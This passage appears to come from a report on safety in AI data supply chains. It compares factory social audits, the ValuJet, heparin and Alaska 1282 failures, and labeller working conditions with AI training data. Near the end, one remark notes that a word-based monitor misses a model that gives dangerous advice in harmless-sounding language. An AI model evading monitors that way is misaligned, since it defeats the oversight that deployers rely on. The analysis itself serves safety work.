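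The provider tends to invest too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees. If it charges a flat subscription and has half the bargaining power, and ρ is 0.5, it collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry as a whole. While the agencies are still topping up the data, this shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the chatbot less safe, since each agency separately buys what the provider could have supplied to all of them. Once the agencies stop topping up, the shortfall makes the chatbot less safe.

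Making the provider pay for accidents does not always improve safety. Tsoy examines the case of providers that charge by usage. If the law only moves part of the existing cost from the agencies to the provider, the provider raises its fees to cover it, and neither safety nor anyone's profit changes. If the law adds new liability, it encourages safety only so far as the firms can do something about the accidents it covers. This is because investment in safety rises and falls with the product of the profit margin and the accident costs that more data can reduce, and new liability lowers the first while raising the second. For example, a margin of 0.50 and reducible costs of 0.010 give a product of 0.0050. New liability that adds 0.005 to the reducible costs and takes 0.05 off the margin raises the product to 0.45 × 0.015 = 0.0068. Liability that falls mostly on accidents nobody can prevent,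 adding 0.001 and taking off 0.10, lowers it to 0.40 × 0.011 = 0.0044.

Tsoy's model has no moral hazard, because the agencies know how much safety data the provider has collected before they agree a fee, so they will pay for it. If they couldn't tell, the provider would have trouble charging for safety work and would probably do less of it, and shifting liability to the provider might then change more than the fees. The model also leaves out the provider's own suppliers and assumes that the agencies are alike and that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. It covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. It is best read as a warning, rather than a forecast, that safety work at one tier can displace safety work at another.

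When Tsoy makes the provider liable, he also assumes that it negotiates over the agencies' own safety investment, because their carelessness now harms it. In practice, the provider would do this through contract terms.

### Passing requirements down by contract

Buyers usually use flow-down clauses to impose requirements on suppliers with whom they have no contract. For example, a developer might require its data vendor to have two qualified reviewers check every medical answer, and to put the same requirement into any subcontract. Without the clause, the vendor could promise two reviewers and then hire a firm that had no obligation to provide them.

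The clause makes skipping the second reviewer a breach of contract, but it doesn't make the breach easier to detect. In the illustration above, a promise alone leaves the subcontractor's expected loss at tier two at $3, below the $4 it saves by skipping the review. The clause must therefore be combined with something that raises the chance of detection or the loss if caught, such as a right for the developer to inspect the subcontractor or a duty on the vendor to report failures. An inspection right that raises detection at tier two from 10 to 15 per cent is enough to make the expected loss exceed the saving. Higher penalties could do the same in theory, but a small subcontractor can't lose more than it has, and at tier three the penalty would need to exceed $80 to deter a $4 saving.

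Most published advice on such clauses for AI data work concerns the treatment of workers. In *Human Layer of AI* (Runyon, 2025), Keri Lloyd of the human rights consultancy Article One Advisors recommends that buyers find out how many layers separate their supplier from the workers and document protections at tiers two and three. Partnership on AI's *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* describes the organisation's guide for buyers' conversations with vendors about working conditions and its template for what buyers should monitor and publish. A developer could use the same channels to ask who checked the safety labels and how. Neither source offers evidence on how often developers do so.

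Lloyd also wants buyers to examine their own prices and deadlines. Every intermediary takes a share of the price, and the clause adds no money for the work it requires. Suppose a developer pays $20 a task and each of two intermediaries keeps a quarter of what it receives. The firm doing the work gets $11.25. Care that costs $4 is a fifth of the original price but more than a third of what that firm receives. A buyer that requires two reviewers but pays enough for only one gives its supplier a reason to make up the second.

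### What the Rana Plaza auditors checked

Clothing brands have relied for decades on supplier codes and private inspections, called social audits, to control conditions in factories they don't own. In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building in Dhaka, Bangladesh, that housed several clothing factories, collapsed. The collapse killed more than 1,130 people and injured more than 2,500, according to *More for show than safety*, published by ECCHR, a human rights organisation in Berlin. Auditors had visited at least twice in the two years before the collapse.

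One set of visits was for Loblaws, a Canadian retailer whose contracts required suppliers to comply with its standards and with local law. *Das v George Weston*, a summary of the later lawsuit, records that Loblaws hired the inspection company Bureau Veritas in 2011 and 2012 and both times chose a "basic social audit". This covered some workplace safety criteria but not the building's structural soundness or compliance with building codes. In June 2012 an affiliate of the German company TÜV Rheinland audited Phantom Apparel, another factory in the building. *Social audits in the textile industry*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, reports that TÜV Rheinland later said nobody had asked it to inspect the structure.

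An auditor could therefore have done everything in the contract and left without knowing whether the building would stand. Loblaws' contracts required its suppliers to obey local law, but the audit it bought didn't test the part of the law that mattered most. The fitness app's launch test had the same weakness, since all 1,000 of its conversations were written as if by adults.

The legal aftermath also depended on what the auditors had agreed to check. In 2018, Ontario's Court of Appeal ruled that the auditor owed the workers no duty to inspect for structural safety, because it hadn't undertaken to do so (Law Times, *No duty of care on service provider to third party*). In Germany, ECCHR and others complained about TÜV Rheinland to the national contact point, a government office that handles complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. OECD records show that the complaint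 concerned the quality of the audit as well as its scope. ECCHR maintains that the auditors failed to report child labour and discrimination. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) interprets the contact point's final statement as clearing the company of joint responsibility for the disaster. ECCHR's *German Ministry of Economic Affairs acknowledges need for reform of factory audits* (2018) instead emphasises the statement's call for talks on publishing audit reports and on whether factory owners should pay for audits.

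A wider audit scope wouldn't have been enough at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Pakistan. In 2012 auditors certified that it met SA8000, a respected standard for working conditions. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped behind locked emergency exits and barred windows. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) point out in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* that the exits and windows clearly violated SA8000 itself. Either the auditors had missed these violations or the factory had hidden them during the audit.

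### Who does the audit and who pays for it

An auditor is also a supplier whose effort the buyer can't see. Short and colleagues tested how much this matters using the records of one of the world's largest social auditing companies. The records covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. Auditors checked each factory against a common list of issues, such as child labour, working hours, pay and blocked exits, and found an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

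The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories couldn't explain the results. They also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors and how many times the factory had been audited. When the factory or its agent paid, auditors reported 8 per cent fewer violations than when the buyer paid, about 5.9 instead of 6.5. Teams with a member who had audited the factory before reported 4 per cent fewer than teams without one. All-female teams reported about 6 per cent more than all-male teams, and mixed teams 7 per cent more.

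Training in audit skills also helped. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses found, on average, one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. Longer experience helped, but with diminishing returns. A graduate degree made no clear difference. Neither did arriving unannounced, which is surprising because people put so much faith in it.

Each of these effects is small. An 8 per cent difference is about half a violation per audit, and a brand that changed only who pays would still depend on the skill of the auditors it sent. The study also counts only what auditors reported. Nobody had an independent record of the problems in each factory, so a higher count could in principle reflect fussier auditors. The researchers couldn't tell how much of the difference came from auditors spotting more problems and how much from their being readier to report them.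 Differences between the factories are a less likely explanation, because the company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability.

The researchers interviewed managers at several auditing firms. None mentioned considering the mix of men and women when choosing auditors, and some saw an advantage in sending the same auditors back because they worked faster. Clients could influence the choice, but very few tried.

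### When audits have worked

The same records contain the most encouraging evidence about audits. A factory's second audit found nearly one violation fewer than its first, and its fourth found 2.8 fewer, a large drop compared with the average of 6.5. This pattern is what one would expect if managers fixed problems they knew auditors would check again, though some factories may have become better at hiding them.

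After the Rana Plaza collapse, many clothing brands signed the Accord, a legally binding agreement to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on fire safety and building repairs at their Bangladeshi suppliers. The Accord's inspectors examined the buildings and published their findings. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Failing workers by design* describes one factory that had made considerable progress by August 2016 but still had more than 40 faults. It says TÜV Rheinland's social audit of the factory left out many of these faults and never mentioned the public list. A boiler later exploded at the factory. The Accord's inspections hadn't covered boilers, and it then started a pilot scheme to include them.

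The Accord did better than earlier audits because it checked for the hazard that had killed people, made its findings available for others to use, and included money for repairs, but it still missed a hazard that was not on its list.

A data buyer faces an extra difficulty, because an inspector can see a locked exit but can't tell from an answer whether anyone has read it. The buyer can address this by planting mistakes. Suppose the chatbot's maker had slipped five wrong answers at random into the 2,000 it sent for checking. Since the supervisor passed a quarter of the answers unread, the chance that at least one planted error fell in that quarter is 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76 per cent. That is far above the 13 per cent needed to make care worthwhile in the earlier illustration, and the buyer has to plant only five answers. But a buyer can plant only the kinds of mistake it already knows about,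 and workers who learn to recognise the planted ones can concentrate on those and neglect the rest, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict.

### Scores and certificates for AI suppliers

Fairwork, a research project at the University of Oxford, runs the nearest thing to a factory audit in AI data work. It scores companies out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and worker representation, using documents, meetings with managers and interviews with workers. It has assessed Appen, Humans in the Loop and Sama, a data-labelling company with centres in Kenya and Uganda that markets itself as a "responsible AI" business.

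Sama invited the first assessment in 2023 and initially scored zero. After it supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, its score rose to five. In its follow-up, Fairwork (2025) couldn't confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24, and lowered the score to three. Sama did not grant access to its sites or approve a survey of all staff, so the researchers found 32 current and recent workers through unions, other contacts and a public call.

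The fall from five to three doesn't mean that conditions got worse. Fairwork reports that some had improved, and Sama made or promised a further 22 changes during the second assessment. Promises helped to earn points in 2023, but in 2025 Fairwork counted only what it could show had happened. A missing point means that Fairwork lacked evidence, not that it had proof of a violation. The second assessment was valuable because a buyer that relied on the 2023 score would have been relying partly on promises.

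Workers can also provide evidence about hidden effort, but Fairwork's findings suggest that they may be unwilling to speak up. Sama has a whistleblowing channel and a policy on freedom of association, but workers told the researchers that they were afraid to complain in case they lost their jobs. Workers who are afraid to report unpaid hours are unlikely to report that their team has stopped reading the answers it labels. This is an inference from evidence about working conditions, because Fairwork doesn't measure whether the labels are right or whether a model trained on them is safe.

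Fairwork now also offers certification to companies that buy data work, to get its standards into their contracts with suppliers. A company earns the lower level, "Fairwork Onboard", while it is still mapping its supply chain and assessing the risks. The higher level, "Fairwork Endorsed", requires lasting improvements, confirmed by follow-up audits.

An AI company is more likely to show its customers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI work. An outside body audits the organisation and certifies that its system meets the standard. The standard is relevant to long chains of contractors because it includes controls for dealing with suppliers and dividing responsibilities among the parties.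 An organisation can leave out controls it judges unnecessary if it records its reasons.

The certificate covers the management system, within a scope that the organisation defines. It doesn't certify that a particular model is safe, that a data vendor's labels are accurate, or that a third-tier subcontractor has any management system. The fitness app's owner could have held a certificate, documented how it chose suppliers and reviewed the risks every year, and still have launched an app that was trained without considering minors. A customer who is offered the certificate can ask which activities it covers, which controls the company left out, and whether anyone has checked the suppliers' actual work.

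## What failures in aviation and medicine show about long supply chains

SabreTech, an aircraft maintenance company in Miami, held a repair certificate from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In May 1996 it delivered five boxes of used parts to its customer ValuJet Airlines, which loaded them onto a passenger flight to Atlanta. The parts started a fire, and all 110 people on board died.

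Investigators have reconstructed what each firm knew and what it passed on, as others have done for a contaminated drug in 2008 and for a panel that blew out of an airliner in 2024. The flow of information broke down differently in each case, so each calls for a different remedy.

### ValuJet 592: a wrong description travels with the part

The boxes held chemical oxygen generators, steel canisters about nine inches long that supply the masks above passengers' seats. Pulling on a mask removes a pin, which lets a spring-loaded striker hit a small explosive charge. The charge starts a chemical reaction that releases oxygen and heats the canister's surface to as much as 500°F (260°C).

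According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash, *In-Flight Fire and Impact with Terrain* (1997), SabreTech's mechanics had removed about 144 generators from two aircraft that ValuJet was adding to its fleet. Most were past their 12-year service life, but about 138 of the 144 could still fire.

ValuJet was the buyer, SabreTech was tier one, and the labour contractors that supplied most of SabreTech's workers were tier two. Of the 587 people who logged hours on ValuJet's aircraft at the site, 442 came from these contractors. About a third of the contract workers held a mechanic's licence, compared with two thirds of SabreTech's own staff, though the NTSB did not list this difference among the causes of the crash.

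ValuJet's work card required the mechanics to put a safety cap over the firing mechanism of any unused generator. SabreTech had no caps in stock, and its contract apparently made ValuJet responsible for supplying them. Neither company obtained any, and the mechanics signed the card anyway. They were working 12-hour shifts seven days a week, and SabreTech owed ValuJet $2,500 for each day an aircraft was late. One inspector knew the caps were missing but signed after hearing that the stores department would deal with it.

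The generators' description then changed as the boxes moved through the building. The mechanics had attached green "repairable" tags and written "out of date" or "expired" on them. Nobody told the shipping department what the boxes contained. A stock clerk, clearing the floor before a potential customer's inspection, saw the green tags and took them to mean the canisters were empty. At his request, a colleague wrote "Oxy Cannisters" and "Empty" on the shipping ticket. ValuJet's loading supervisor showed the ticket to the first officer, and they accepted the boxes. The NTSB concluded that accepting them was not unreasonable, given what the two had been told.

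SabreTech's own rules called for red tags, which marked condemned parts. The investigators thought red tags would probably have made no difference, because the clerk misunderstood both tag colours and sent parts with either tag back to the customer. Safety caps would very likely have prevented the fire, even if the mislabelled boxes had still been on the aircraft.

ValuJet had several chances to find the problem. It had three representatives at SabreTech, two of them consultants from other firms. One said he had seen generators without caps on a rack, warned the mechanics that they were hazardous and asked for the box to be moved, but he never found out where it went. SabreTech's managers denied that he had raised it with them. ValuJet had also audited SabreTech in February 1996, with the next audit due by April 1998. The 1996 audit found, among other things, poorly labelled spray bottles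 and incomplete records of scrapped parts, but like the audits at Rana Plaza, it missed the hazard that later killed people.

The last safeguard was the cargo hold, which had no smoke detector or extinguisher. Its designers had relied on limiting the air supply to put out any fire, but oxygen generators supply their own oxygen, so this protection failed. The NTSB had recommended detectors and extinguishers in 1988, and it concluded that the aircraft would probably not have crashed if the FAA had required them.

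The NTSB named three probable causes: SabreTech's failure to prepare and identify the generators properly, ValuJet's failure to oversee its contractors, and the FAA's failure to require fire protection in such holds. The board's chairman, Jim Hall, described "failure up and down the line", according to Lopez in FlightGlobal. The NTSB accepted that airlines can subcontract successfully, but held that an airline "cannot delegate its responsibility" for safety. US nuclear regulations apply the same principle to quality assurance.

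After the crash, the FAA required airlines to audit their main maintenance contractors and make sure they kept following the airline's procedures. In December 1996 the US transport department banned oxygen generators as cargo on passenger aircraft. The ban didn't stop every shipment. Investigators learned of another one, on a Continental Airlines passenger flight, before they finished their report.

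### Heparin: a test is blind to an unforeseen defect

Heparin prevents blood clots, and manufacturers make it from pig intestines. In early 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received many reports of adverse reactions in patients who had taken it. Much of the concern was about heparin from the US company Baxter, which got the drug's active ingredient from a Chinese plant, Changzhou SPL.

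Nelson (2008) told the US House of Representatives that workshops extracted crude heparin from the intestines and that Techpool, a Chinese firm, collected it to supply that plant. Techpool also owned part of Changzhou SPL, together with the American company Scientific Protein Laboratories. If the plant was Baxter's tier-one supplier, Techpool was tier two and the workshops were tier three. Some of the workshops were unregulated family businesses, according to the US broadcaster PBS (2008). FDA inspections were on average 2.7 years apart at plants in the United States and more than 30 years apart at plants in China.

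The FDA (2008) identified the contaminant as over-sulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper compound not approved as a drug in the United States. It made up about 2 to 50 per cent of the active ingredient in some samples. BioPharm International reported that 20 of 28 samples from the plant contained it. Janet Woodcock, a senior FDA official, said nobody had detected it earlier because it reacted much like heparin.

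Testing more samples in the same way would not have helped, because the test could not distinguish the contaminant from the drug. Even a test that caught only one contaminated sample in ten would have had an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 20 (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). According to the Los Angeles Times' *Contaminated heparin called a global issue*, someone might have added the compound to make the heparin seem more potent, or it might have got in by accident. If someone added it deliberately, they probably chose it partly because it would pass the test.

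The plant's checks on its suppliers could have caught what the purity test missed. In its warning letter to Changzhou SPL, the FDA criticised how the plant evaluated suppliers and said it had accepted material from unacceptable vendors and had no way to remove impurities. An inspector who visited the workshops might have found the cheaper compound in a storeroom, with delivery notes showing that it wasn't heparin.

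Responsibility was harder to settle than in the ValuJet case. Nelson thought someone had added the compound to crude heparin in China, but in April 2008 FDA officials still did not know how it had entered the supply chain. 6abc's *Heparin* reported that Chinese officials denied the compound had caused the reactions, saying that patients had also reacted to batches without it. They added that a manager from the American parent company ran the plant. Baxter answered that it had reports of reactions to batches that did contain the compound.

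Both observations could be true, since an uncontaminated drug can have side effects too. A higher rate of reactions to contaminated batches would settle the question, as would an explanation of how the compound harms people. According to a later BioPharm International report, Woodcock said that researchers had found a solid mechanism for the harm, and she acknowledged that her Chinese colleagues were sceptical.

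By then the problem extended well beyond Baxter. PBS reported that contaminated heparin from 12 Chinese factories had reached 11 countries. Some manufacturers also found the compound in low-molecular-weight heparin, a separate drug made from ordinary heparin.

The FDA put a border alert on heparin from the plant. It later issued guidance on monitoring crude heparin, and the organisation that sets US drug standards published new ones for heparin, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. Testing for the contaminant then added another tier to the supply chain, and the FDA later sent a warning letter to a Chinese contract laboratory hired to do that testing.

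Opinions of the FDA's own work differ. *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), by the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, is favourable. According to RAPS, members of Congress later complained that the FDA had ignored leads from a foreign regulator that inspected two Chinese heparin firms in 2008.

### Alaska Airlines 1282: a record of rework is missing

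On 5 January 2024 a panel came off a nearly new Boeing 737-9 as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening where an emergency exit could go. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) found that the four bolts meant to stop it moving upward were already missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft. The plug had crept up by fractions of an inch on earlier flights. Investigators told a meeting covered by the radio station Michigan Public (2025) that any one of the bolts could have prevented the accident.

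Spirit AeroSystems, Boeing's tier-one supplier, had made the plug in Malaysia and installed it in a fuselage in Wichita, Kansas. Its records show that its Wichita staff closed the plug with the bolts in place in July 2023. Quik Tek, a supplier to Spirit, had installed rivets in the frame beside the plug. When the fuselage reached Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, Boeing's staff found five of these rivets faulty. Spirit agreed to replace them, using local contractors it had hired to work at Renton.

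A few days later, one of these contractors recorded that the rivets had been replaced. A Boeing inspector looked at them and found that someone had only painted over them. Spirit said that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another one he was working on. Boeing caught this error because its inspector checked the rivets as well as the paperwork.

Replacing the rivets meant taking out the bolts and opening the door plug. Only Boeing's staff could do this, and Boeing's rules required them to create a removal record, but nobody did. The record would have listed the steps for putting everything back and required a quality inspector to approve the result.

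Several people at Boeing knew that the door plug had to be opened. On 17 September someone wrote in an internal message tracker that any removal had to be written up first, and the next morning someone wrote that a mechanic was opening the door. But the tracker was for requests and updates and was not part of the aircraft's production records, so nothing written there could trigger an inspection.

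The most experienced member of the door team, who had worked on 737 doors for about 25 years, was on leave that day and the next. None of the four other members investigators interviewed had ever opened a door plug. By the evening of 19 September someone had closed the plug, and a photograph taken then shows no bolts in the three visible positions. The next day an inspector signed off the job after confirming that every step related to the rivets had a signature. She didn't look at the aircraft, and interior panels already covered the plug.

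Spirit's records for the plug were accurate when it shipped the fuselage. Boeing's work then made them out of date, so even perfect supplier documents would have described a plug with all its bolts.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, and said that the FAA's ineffective supervision had contributed. It could not establish who had opened or closed the door plug. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long, and Boeing had substantially revised them 11 times in ten years. They were involved in 16 regulatory compliance issues between 2018 and 2023. After the accident, Boeing searched its production records and found 62 documented cases of staff opening or removing a door plug, all with the proper paperwork, but the search could not find openings that nobody had recorded.

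Boeing has since revised the instructions and allows only workers with extra training to start a removal. In November 2024 the FAA approved new production steps that include a check of the plug bolts on every new aircraft of this kind. The NTSB also recommended an improved plug design for new aircraft and those already in service.

### The same failures in AI development

These accidents show how information gets lost when work changes hands, including between departments of one company. We can't conclude from them that long chains are more dangerous than short ones. Investigators study failures, so there is no comparison with the many contractors whose work caused no harm, and Boeing's own staff left out the bolts. The AI examples that follow are hypothetical.

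Suppose a data vendor delivers 100,000 conversations with a column headed "reviewed". The vendor uses the word to mean that an automatic filter found no banned terms, but the developer thinks a person read each conversation and judged it harmless. This misunderstanding can happen without anyone lying, just as nobody at SabreTech needed to lie for "expired" to become "empty". Stricter labels might not help, as the green and red tags showed. The vendor could define each label when it delivers the data, and the developer could read a few dozen conversations to check whether the definitions fit.

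Developers can use agreement between labellers to judge the quality of rankings, but this check can fail in the same way as the heparin test. If two labellers secretly ask the same chatbot which answer is better, they will agree more often than two people who think for themselves, so the shortcut raises the score that is supposed to detect poor work. Checking more rankings for agreement won't expose the shortcut. The developer needs other evidence, such as how long each labeller spent on an answer, or whether they can explain their choice in an interview.

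Rework can also go unrecorded in AI training. An engineer investigating a fault might remove 5,000 examples of safe refusals from the training data, fix the fault and forget to put them back. Colleagues might discuss the change in a chat channel while the training record still lists the approved dataset. The vendor's documents are accurate, and a reviewer who checks only for signatures will find none missing. This failure should be easier to prevent in software than in a factory. A program can compare the data used with the approved version and stop the training run if they differ, whereas Boeing needed a person to notice that bolts were missing behind a wall panel.

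### Where the comparison breaks down

The day after the door plug accident, the FAA grounded 171 Boeing 737-9s until inspectors had checked their plugs. By the end of January, they had finished all but four of the aircraft. Each aircraft has two plugs with four retaining bolts each, so the job involved at most 1,368 of these bolts. An inspector can see whether a bolt is there, and fitting a missing one changes nothing else about the aircraft.

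No such repair is possible for a bad batch of training data. In simplified form, each step of training changes the model's weights like this:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η gₜ(wₜ)

Here wₜ stands for all the weights at step t, gₜ is the change computed from the current batch of data, and η sets the size of the step. Each gₜ also depends on the current weights, so a bad batch at step 100 affects the changes computed from every later batch. Subtracting only the step 100 change at the end would leave those later effects in place.

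The most dependable remedy is to return to a copy of the model saved before step 100 and retrain it without the bad batch. This may be very expensive, and it is possible only if the developer kept such a copy and knows which batch was bad. Further training might suppress the unwanted behaviour more cheaply, but someone would then have to show that the behaviour was also absent in untested situations.

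Heparin is a closer comparison than a door plug because, like training data, it is a mixture. If one workshop in 20 adulterates its product and the plant keeps each workshop's heparin separate, 5 per cent of the plant's lots are contaminated. If a middleman blends all 20 supplies first, every lot contains some of the adulterant. Training blends its inputs even more thoroughly, since data from every vendor can affect the same weights. But drugs come in numbered lots, which a manufacturer can recall, and any that remain eventually expire.

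How far a developer can recall a flawed model depends on how it was released. If customers use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it within minutes, much faster than anyone can recall a drug. If people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't get those copies back. Other companies may also have fine-tuned the model or trained their own models on its outputs, and the flaw may persist in those models, as the contaminant did in low-molecular-weight heparin.

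Copying also makes some checks easier. Inspectors had to check each aircraft separately, and every one they checked had its bolts. Copies of a model have identical weights, so a flaw found in one is present in all of them. One good test can therefore cover millions of users, as long as they use the model with the same instructions and tools.

AI failures are harder to investigate for two further reasons. Much of what a model does has no agreed specification comparable to Boeing's drawing of where each bolt belonged, so people can dispute whether an answer is a defect at all. A harmful answer can also go unnoticed, unlike an air crash, because it may look like an ordinary mistake to the one person who reads it. In the heparin case, reports of reactions reached the FDA before anyone knew what the contaminant was, and chemists then knew which product to examine. Deployers could similarly collect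 reports of harmful answers and send them to the developer.

The practice of inspecting and replacing a single faulty part therefore carries over least to AI. Checks before the handover matter more for AI than for aviation or medicine, because much less can be undone afterwards. The buyer's duty to know what its contractors are doing carries over fully, since it does not depend on the part being a physical object.

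A smoke detector in the cargo hold would have warned the pilots whichever company had made the mistake. Deployers who monitor a model's answers can likewise catch some failures without knowing which supplier caused them. But the hold's designers had assumed that a fire would run out of air, and this cargo supplied its own oxygen. A monitor that looks for dangerous words has a similar weakness if the model has learned to give dangerous advice in harmless-sounding language.

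## Data work: what labellers are told, how they are paid and what that does to the labels

Developers can rarely undo the effects of a bad batch of labels after training on it, so it matters a lot how people make the labels. Working conditions at the far end of the contracting chain could affect a model's behaviour in three steps: poor conditions lead people to label carelessly or guess, the reward model learns to give high scores to wrong answers, and the main model learns to produce those answers. Workers' accounts and surveys provide evidence on the first step, and experiments on models provide evidence on the other two. No public study appears to trace how conditions at a particular vendor affect the behaviour of a particular product.

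Much of the evidence on the first step comes from the United States. For the Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, the Alphabet Workers Union and TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers and held 15 long interviews. Both organisations campaign for these workers, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages are a rough guide.

The most detailed accounts come from GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company that supplies raters for Google's chatbot Gemini and for the AI summaries in Google's search results. Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees for the Guardian, and *The Guardian Did the Right Thing* (Casilli, 2025) reposts her article in full. At its peak GlobalLogic had almost 2,000 of the better-paid "super raters" alone, and The Nation (2025) quotes an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI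 workers at seven to ten contractors. Ten interviews are too few to show how common the reported experiences were among these workers.

### What raters know about the task

One GlobalLogic rater had worked on five projects without learning where her ratings went or what Google used them for. She told Bansal that raters got as little information as possible and that their guidelines changed too quickly for anyone to apply them consistently.

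Raters need to know what an answer is for because they often have to choose between two flawed ones. Suppose one answer about a headache is complete but full of medical terms, and another is clear but leaves out a warning sign. The first may be better for a doctor, but a member of the public might not understand it. Raters who don't know who will read the answer have to guess, and they will guess differently.

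Changes to the guidelines cause a separate problem. In April 2025 GlobalLogic gave its raters a guideline that let a model repeat hate speech, sexual material or lies from the user's input, as long as the model didn't produce them itself. Rachael Sawyer, a rater from Texas, said that answers that had broken the rules a year earlier were now acceptable. Google replied that its policy on hate speech had not changed. But it had added an exception in December 2024 for cases where benefits to the public outweigh the harm, and the new guideline may simply have applied that exception.

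A developer may reasonably change its rule on such cases, and the new rule may be better, since a model that can't repeat a slur can't help a teacher discuss it. But labels made under the old rule stay in the training data. If half the examples predate the change, a reward model trained on all of them will score repeating the slur about as highly as refusing. The developer can avoid this by recording which version of the guideline each rater used and relabelling or dropping the older examples.

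Raters also work on subjects they don't know. Rebecca Jackson-Artis, a writer with less than a week's training, had to enter details of chemotherapy options for bladder cancer. Another rater had to check the accuracy of answers about astrophysics and mathematics, of which he said he had "no knowledge". Google had told contractors in December 2024 that they could no longer skip prompts for lack of expertise. They were to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

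A developer could use the note to send flagged answers to a specialist or to leave those ratings out. If it instead combines those ratings with the others, the instruction replaces missing ratings with unreliable ones. The problem extends beyond GlobalLogic. In the Communications Workers of America survey, 87 per cent of workers said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

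### How much time they have

Sawyer had to complete dozens of tasks a day, each within ten minutes. Another GlobalLogic rater started with 30 minutes a task, but after six months her limit was cut to 15. In that time she had to read, check and rate answers of about 500 words each, sometimes longer. The shorter limit made her doubt the quality of her work.

If a task contains two answers totalling 1,000 words, a rater reading 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read them. A 30-minute timer leaves 26 minutes for checking, enough to look up eight claims at three minutes each. A 15-minute timer leaves 11 minutes, enough for three claims, so halving the time removes more than half of the checking. The rater will probably spend the remaining time on claims that look suspicious, and so is most likely to miss falsehoods that are confident and well written.

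Instructions about speed can also contradict instructions about quality. Supervisors first told Jackson-Artis not to worry about time. Within days they were asking why a task had taken her an hour, and two months later one told her to "just get the numbers done". In the union's survey, more than half of those who worked to an estimated time per task felt it was often too short for accurate work. The survey recorded workers' opinions, and nobody regraded their answers to check whether rushed ones were worse.

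### How pay affects an honest answer

The surveyed workers earned a median of $15 an hour for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 per cent said they were paid for this time. Someone with the median pay and hours who also waits eight unpaid hours makes $435 for 37 hours, or less than $12 an hour. Such a worker has a reason to accept any task that appears, including one she doesn't understand.

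Payment on acceptance can distort the labels more directly. Crowdwork platforms often pay only if the client approves the work, and a common way to judge a label is to compare it with another rater's. Suppose a task pays $2 for a matching label, and a rater thinks an answer is dangerous but expects four in five other raters to miss the danger. Marking the answer dangerous earns her 40 cents on average and marking it safe earns her $1.60, so she does best by predicting what others will say. This affects safety labels most, because the most valuable label is often one that only a careful minority would give.

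GlobalLogic paid raters by the hour, from $16 for generalist raters and $21 for super raters, but it also pressured them to agree. When two raters disagreed, they met to reach consensus. One worker said the more domineering of the two would bully the other into changing their answer. Casilli, a sociologist who studies data workers, told Bansal that such meetings can improve accuracy, but that more confident or motivated people may sway the result. The developer then sees two matching labels and can't tell whether the raters cleared up a misunderstanding or one of them gave in. The developer could keep both original labels alongside the agreed one.

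### Where a worried rater can go

In May 2023 a contract worker for Appen told the US Congress in a letter that the pace of work would make Bard, the forerunner of Gemini, a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. In 2024 Google's search summaries advised one user to put glue on pizza and another to eat rocks. A GlobalLogic super rater told Bansal that people who had worked on the model weren't very surprised, because they had already seen "a lot of crazy stuff".

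This shows that raters can have useful safety information beyond the scores they submit, though not that bad ratings caused the glue answer or that Google hadn't heard about such outputs. A form with boxes only for accuracy and style gives raters nowhere to warn that the product isn't ready.

Workers also have reasons to keep quiet. In September 2025 GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people after several had complained about pay, according to an AFP story republished in Casilli's *New Report by AFP* (2025). The firm had been cutting staff all year, so the timing doesn't prove retaliation, and the complaints were about employment, not the safety of Gemini. But the dismissals may have made raters as afraid to complain as the Sama workers whom Fairwork interviewed. Confidentiality agreements make it riskier for workers to take complaints outside the company.

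### How buyers set the conditions

GlobalLogic chose the timers and held the meetings, but a vendor has limited freedom when a few customers provide much of its income. Silva found data vendors that got between 14 and 48 per cent of their revenue from a single client. The largest buyers use many vendors and can move work between them.

Appen's US workers on Google projects campaigned for better pay and won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. About a year later, in 2024, Google ended the contract, which had brought in roughly 30 per cent of Appen's revenue. Appen cut costs by $13.5 million, and at least 100 direct employees lost their jobs. Nobody has published the number of independent workers affected. Google said it wanted to be more efficient and would transfer the work to new suppliers. The pay rise may have had nothing to do with the decision, but other vendors could still conclude that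 raising wages puts contracts at risk.

Buyers left Scale AI for reasons unrelated to the quality of its labels. Meta's investment in June 2025 led Google to leave, and OpenAI then also began phasing out its work with the company (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*). A month later Scale AI announced that it was cutting 200 employees (14 per cent of its staff) and 500 contractors. The company told Silva that it remained independent and that there was "no evidence linking the Meta investment to contributor earnings or opportunities".

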